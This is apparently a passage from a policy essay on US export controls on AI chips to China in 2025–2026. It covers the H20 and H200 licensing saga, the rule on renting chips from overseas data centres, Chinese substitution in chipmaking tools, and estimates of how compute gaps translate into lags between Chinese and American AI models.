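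Under a deal negotiated in London in June, the United States would lift its curbs on chip-design software, jet engines and ethane, and China would approve rare-earth exports. Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) reports that the talks did not end the software ban immediately. The Commerce Department withdrew its letter to Synopsys (2025) on 2 July and lifted the ethane restriction the same day, according to Oman Observer's *US lifts curbs for chip design software due to trade war truce* (2025).

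Washington gave up a restriction less than six weeks old to restart shipments that China had held up since the spring, so neither government gained much that it had lacked in March.

In September 2025 the United States published the Affiliates Rule, which extended its trade blacklist to affiliates of the companies on it. China tightened its own rare-earth controls in October, and in November both governments suspended their new measures for a year. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, has since prolonged the American suspension to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). China extended its waivers for critical minerals to the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026).

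The suspension helps Chinese chipmakers, because some affiliates of blacklisted companies can still buy American tools. The control that hurts China most, the ban on EUV scanners, does not appear in the published terms of either deal.

### The chips that Beijing would not let in

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the American limits on chip sales to China. Washington blocked it in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, but Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. McGuire called this refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". China was too short of compute to turn down chips it could use, so it was probably holding out for better ones.

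In December 2025 Washington offered the H200 chip, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. In January it began reviewing licence applications case by case, and it approved sales to ten Chinese companies. The chips had to pass through the United States, where the government charged a 25% tariff.

Beijing then held back most of the H200s too:

- **Spring 2026:** Nvidia had orders but had not delivered one chip, according to Tom's Hardware. American rules required buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing had told companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations.
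- **July:** A senior American official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports were still "trivial", as Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reports.
- **August:** ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company's American allowance was up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.
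- **Early November:** About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to unnamed people in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).
- **17 November:** Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed H200-generation products to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them in the previous quarter, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

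The last two figures are hard to reconcile. If each chip sells for $30,000, which is a guess, $2.4 billion pays for about 80,000 H200s, far fewer than 600,000. Either the stockpile is smaller than Reuters' sources believe, or Nvidia had not yet booked most of those chips as sales. In H100-equivalents, 600,000 H200s would equal about two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 output, and 80,000 would equal 9%.

Beijing's conduct looks more like industrial policy than the negotiating tactic McGuire describes, because a negotiating tactic should have ended once Washington offered the better chip. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies they could buy a limited number of H200s, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, to train models, but should favour Chinese processors for running them. That would limit foreign chips to training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and reserve the rest of the market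 for Huawei and its Chinese rivals.

Chinese companies want far more Nvidia chips than Beijing allows. One source in the Reuters report said that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on the unofficial market in October, about three times as much as a year earlier. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that needs no American licence, at a total list price above $35 billion. Chinese companies would therefore pay a great deal for the chips Washington controls, but Washington is bargaining with Beijing, which would rather they didn't buy them.

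In the same week that Nvidia stopped shipping, the US also restricted China's access to rented chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. Renting 100,000 of Nvidia's B300s, the case considered earlier, would provide about 450 times the threshold.

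Data centres that already serve Chinese customers at this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts systems that recommend products or posts, so Chinese shopping and video apps can keep renting access to advanced chips for that purpose.

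| | What Washington did | What Beijing did | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software | Banned it in May 2025, allowed it in July | Approved rare-earth exports | On sale |
| Affiliates Rule | Published it in September 2025, suspended it in November | Suspended its wider mineral controls | Both suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| H20 | Blocked it in April 2025, allowed it in July | Discouraged purchases | Overtaken by the H200 |
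| H200 | Licensed it from January 2026 | Admitted small batches from August | Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Rented chips | Required licences from 19 November 2026 | – | Existing providers have until mid-February |

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on the day the rental rule took effect. They left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved and expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

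### Whether to keep selling chips

McGuire argues for withholding chips because Huawei's output is a small and shrinking fraction of Nvidia's, and Chinese demand is growing much faster than Chinese supply. The compute used to train a leading model has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. American cloud companies spend seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, which McGuire attributes mainly to China's lack of chips. If China had bought 3 million H200s in 2026 and split them among four companies, each could have built a data centre about three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus, the largest at the time.

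Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the policy change shrank the gap between Nvidia's best chip and the best one restricted countries could buy from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. They also found that the speed of Nvidia's chips on sixteen-bit numbers doubles every 1.43 years. At that pace, the wider gap equals about six and a half years of progress and the narrower one about two and a half.

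Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November, argued instead that the controls had "already largely backfired" and said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen to zero. Analysts at Bernstein put that share at 66% in 2024. In April he told an interviewer that giving up the market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

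Huang was defending his company's sales, but he had a point about software. Developers who write for Nvidia's chips tend to stay with them, and Chinese developers have begun to move away. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's processors, and gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to it. Lifting the controls later would not automatically bring those developers back.

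At present, the chips Nvidia sells in China mostly don't replace chips Huawei would have sold, because Huawei sells everything it can make and memory limits how much that is. An imported H200 therefore adds to China's compute, and refusing to sell one does not give Huawei the memory to make more chips. Sales could still slow Huawei by lowering its prices and the profits it reinvests, but Beijing can make up the difference with subsidies and purchasing rules. So McGuire has the better argument on finished chips as long as memory limits Huawei's output.

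Nvidia's loss of the market is also partly Beijing's doing, since for most of 2026 Washington was willing to license the H200.

### Substitution in chipmaking tools

The argument that export controls strengthen Chinese industry is more convincing for chipmaking tools than for chips. A factory that can buy the best foreign machine has little reason to risk a Chinese one, and toolmakers need customers to improve. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) reports on a study that concluded Chinese companies benefited from the restrictions.

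Chinese factories bought about 10% of their equipment from domestic suppliers in 2022, the year the United States imposed its broad controls, and 35% in 2025, according to figures from China's semiconductor industry association reported by Tom's Hardware. Beijing's target was 30%. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, had sales of 6 billion yuan in 2020 and 27 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

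China was trying to replace foreign chipmaking tools long before 2022. The state subsidised its toolmakers even before the "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015, but seven years into the plan their share of the domestic market was only about 10%. Even if that share had started from zero, the same pace would have brought it to about 14% by 2025, and it reached 35%. The projection is crude, because young industries often grow slowly and then quickly, and Chinese toolmakers might have been about to speed up anyway. But the jump came just after American suppliers became unreliable, so the controls probably caused a good part of it.

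Domestic suppliers are strongest in etching and thin-film deposition, where American companies had been among the leading suppliers. Chinese firms already had competitive products there, so the pressure to replace foreign machines worked. Domestic suppliers' share of lithography purchases is less than half their share in etching and deposition, and most of the lithography machines they sell are for older chips and packaging. Better etching tools help a factory that prints each layer in several steps, but they do not replace the scanner.

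The domestic share will probably keep rising whatever Washington does, because of Beijing's 50% rule for new factory capacity. Lifting the controls would no longer restore the market that foreign toolmakers had in 2022. Still, in March the heads of several companies, including Naura, joined one of SMIC's founders in calling the Chinese industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

The Soviet Union is the usual precedent for a large state that tried to build computers under a Western embargo. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their export bans through a committee called CoCom. In the late 1960s Moscow decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers, and for decades its agents and front companies bought Western chips and the machines to make them. Soviet factories copied designs years late and struggled to make them reliably in volume. It is hard to say how much of this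 the embargo caused, because the Soviet Union also had a planned economy with little competition and a tiny consumer electronics industry. China's chipmakers, by contrast, serve a huge commercial market. They spent a record $49.5 billion on equipment in 2024, which gives foreign toolmakers a strong reason to oppose the controls. Moscow also never answered the embargo with anything as effective as China's rare-earth restrictions.

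### Why Chinese models are closer than Chinese chips

The best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the strongest public American models. That is a small gap for a country whose leading chip designer produces less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia.

This is partly because training one model takes only a small share of a country's chips. Suppose a large training run needs 10^26 operations and each H100 achieves 40% of its rated speed. About 33,000 H100s could finish it in 90 days. China's own chip production for 2026 is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, so the run would occupy 3% of that output. Huawei's less mature software would raise that figure, but China could supply even several times as many chips.

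Better algorithms also shorten the lag, because they reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. If Chinese researchers learn the same methods soon after American ones, the lag depends on both trends:

years behind = ln(gap in training compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth in compute × yearly gain in efficiency)

The table uses McGuire's figure of 4.2 for the growth in compute and assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year.

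| Gap in training compute | Lag from compute alone | Lag with better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 months | 5 months |
| 10 times | 19 months | 11 months |
| 26 times | 27 months | 15 months |

A lag of some months is consistent with a three- to tenfold gap in compute between the largest training runs. That is much narrower than the 26-fold gap between Nvidia's output and Huawei's, because a Chinese lab can put a large share of its chips into one model. The formula suggests that the lag in models will grow slowly. If the gap in training compute widened as fast as the gap in output does in McGuire's high case, the lag would grow by only about four months over two years.

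DeepSeek's V4, for example, has up to a trillion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each word, which cuts the arithmetic per word about 27-fold. American labs use similar designs, so the method does not put China ahead, but it makes a capable model possible with fewer chips.

A follower can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. The leader has already run the experiments that taught its model to answer well, and the follower needs only the text. If the follower collects a million answers of 5,000 words each, one chip writing 1,000 words a second across all its users could produce them in about two months. That is far less compute than 33,000 chips provide in three months. But the follower still has to train its own base model and needs access to a better one, so distillation is more useful for keeping up than for taking the lead.

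Chinese labs also train on foreign chips, whether bought, smuggled or rented, so the small gap in models is weak evidence of what China could do with its own chips alone. If the new rule on rented chips works, models trained after early 2027 will be a better test.

### What the extra chips still decide

Once a lab has a good model, its chips determine how much it can use the model. With 100,000 chips that can each write 1,000 words a second, a lab could give more than 500 million people 5,000 words each every day, even if the chips averaged a third of capacity because most people use them at the same times of day. A country that gets about a million H100-equivalents a year has enough compute to provide chatbots for everyone.

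AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, need far more computing power. If an agent writes 5 million words a day, the same 100,000 chips running nonstop support only about 1.7 million agents. These numbers are rough, and processing long documents would lower them, but they suggest China will feel the shortage mainly in automated work. Chinese companies seem to feel it already, judging by the prices they pay for smuggled servers.

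Experiments compete with training for the same chips. A lab with 50,000 chips that assigns 33,000 to training its next model has 17,000 left for research and customers. A lab with 300,000 that assigns the same number has 267,000 left. The second lab has six times as many chips but almost 16 times as many to spare, so it can try many more ideas before choosing one to scale up. DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint, most recently, according to McGuire, in the December 2025 technical paper for its V3.2 model.

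The smaller lab can partly make up for this by reading what others publish and copying what works, which takes little compute as long as the leaders' methods leak out within months. This would become harder if AI agents took over much of the research, because the number of chips would limit the number of researchers as well as experiments. A compute gap that now delays China by months could then delay it by more each year, even if Huawei's share of world output stopped falling.
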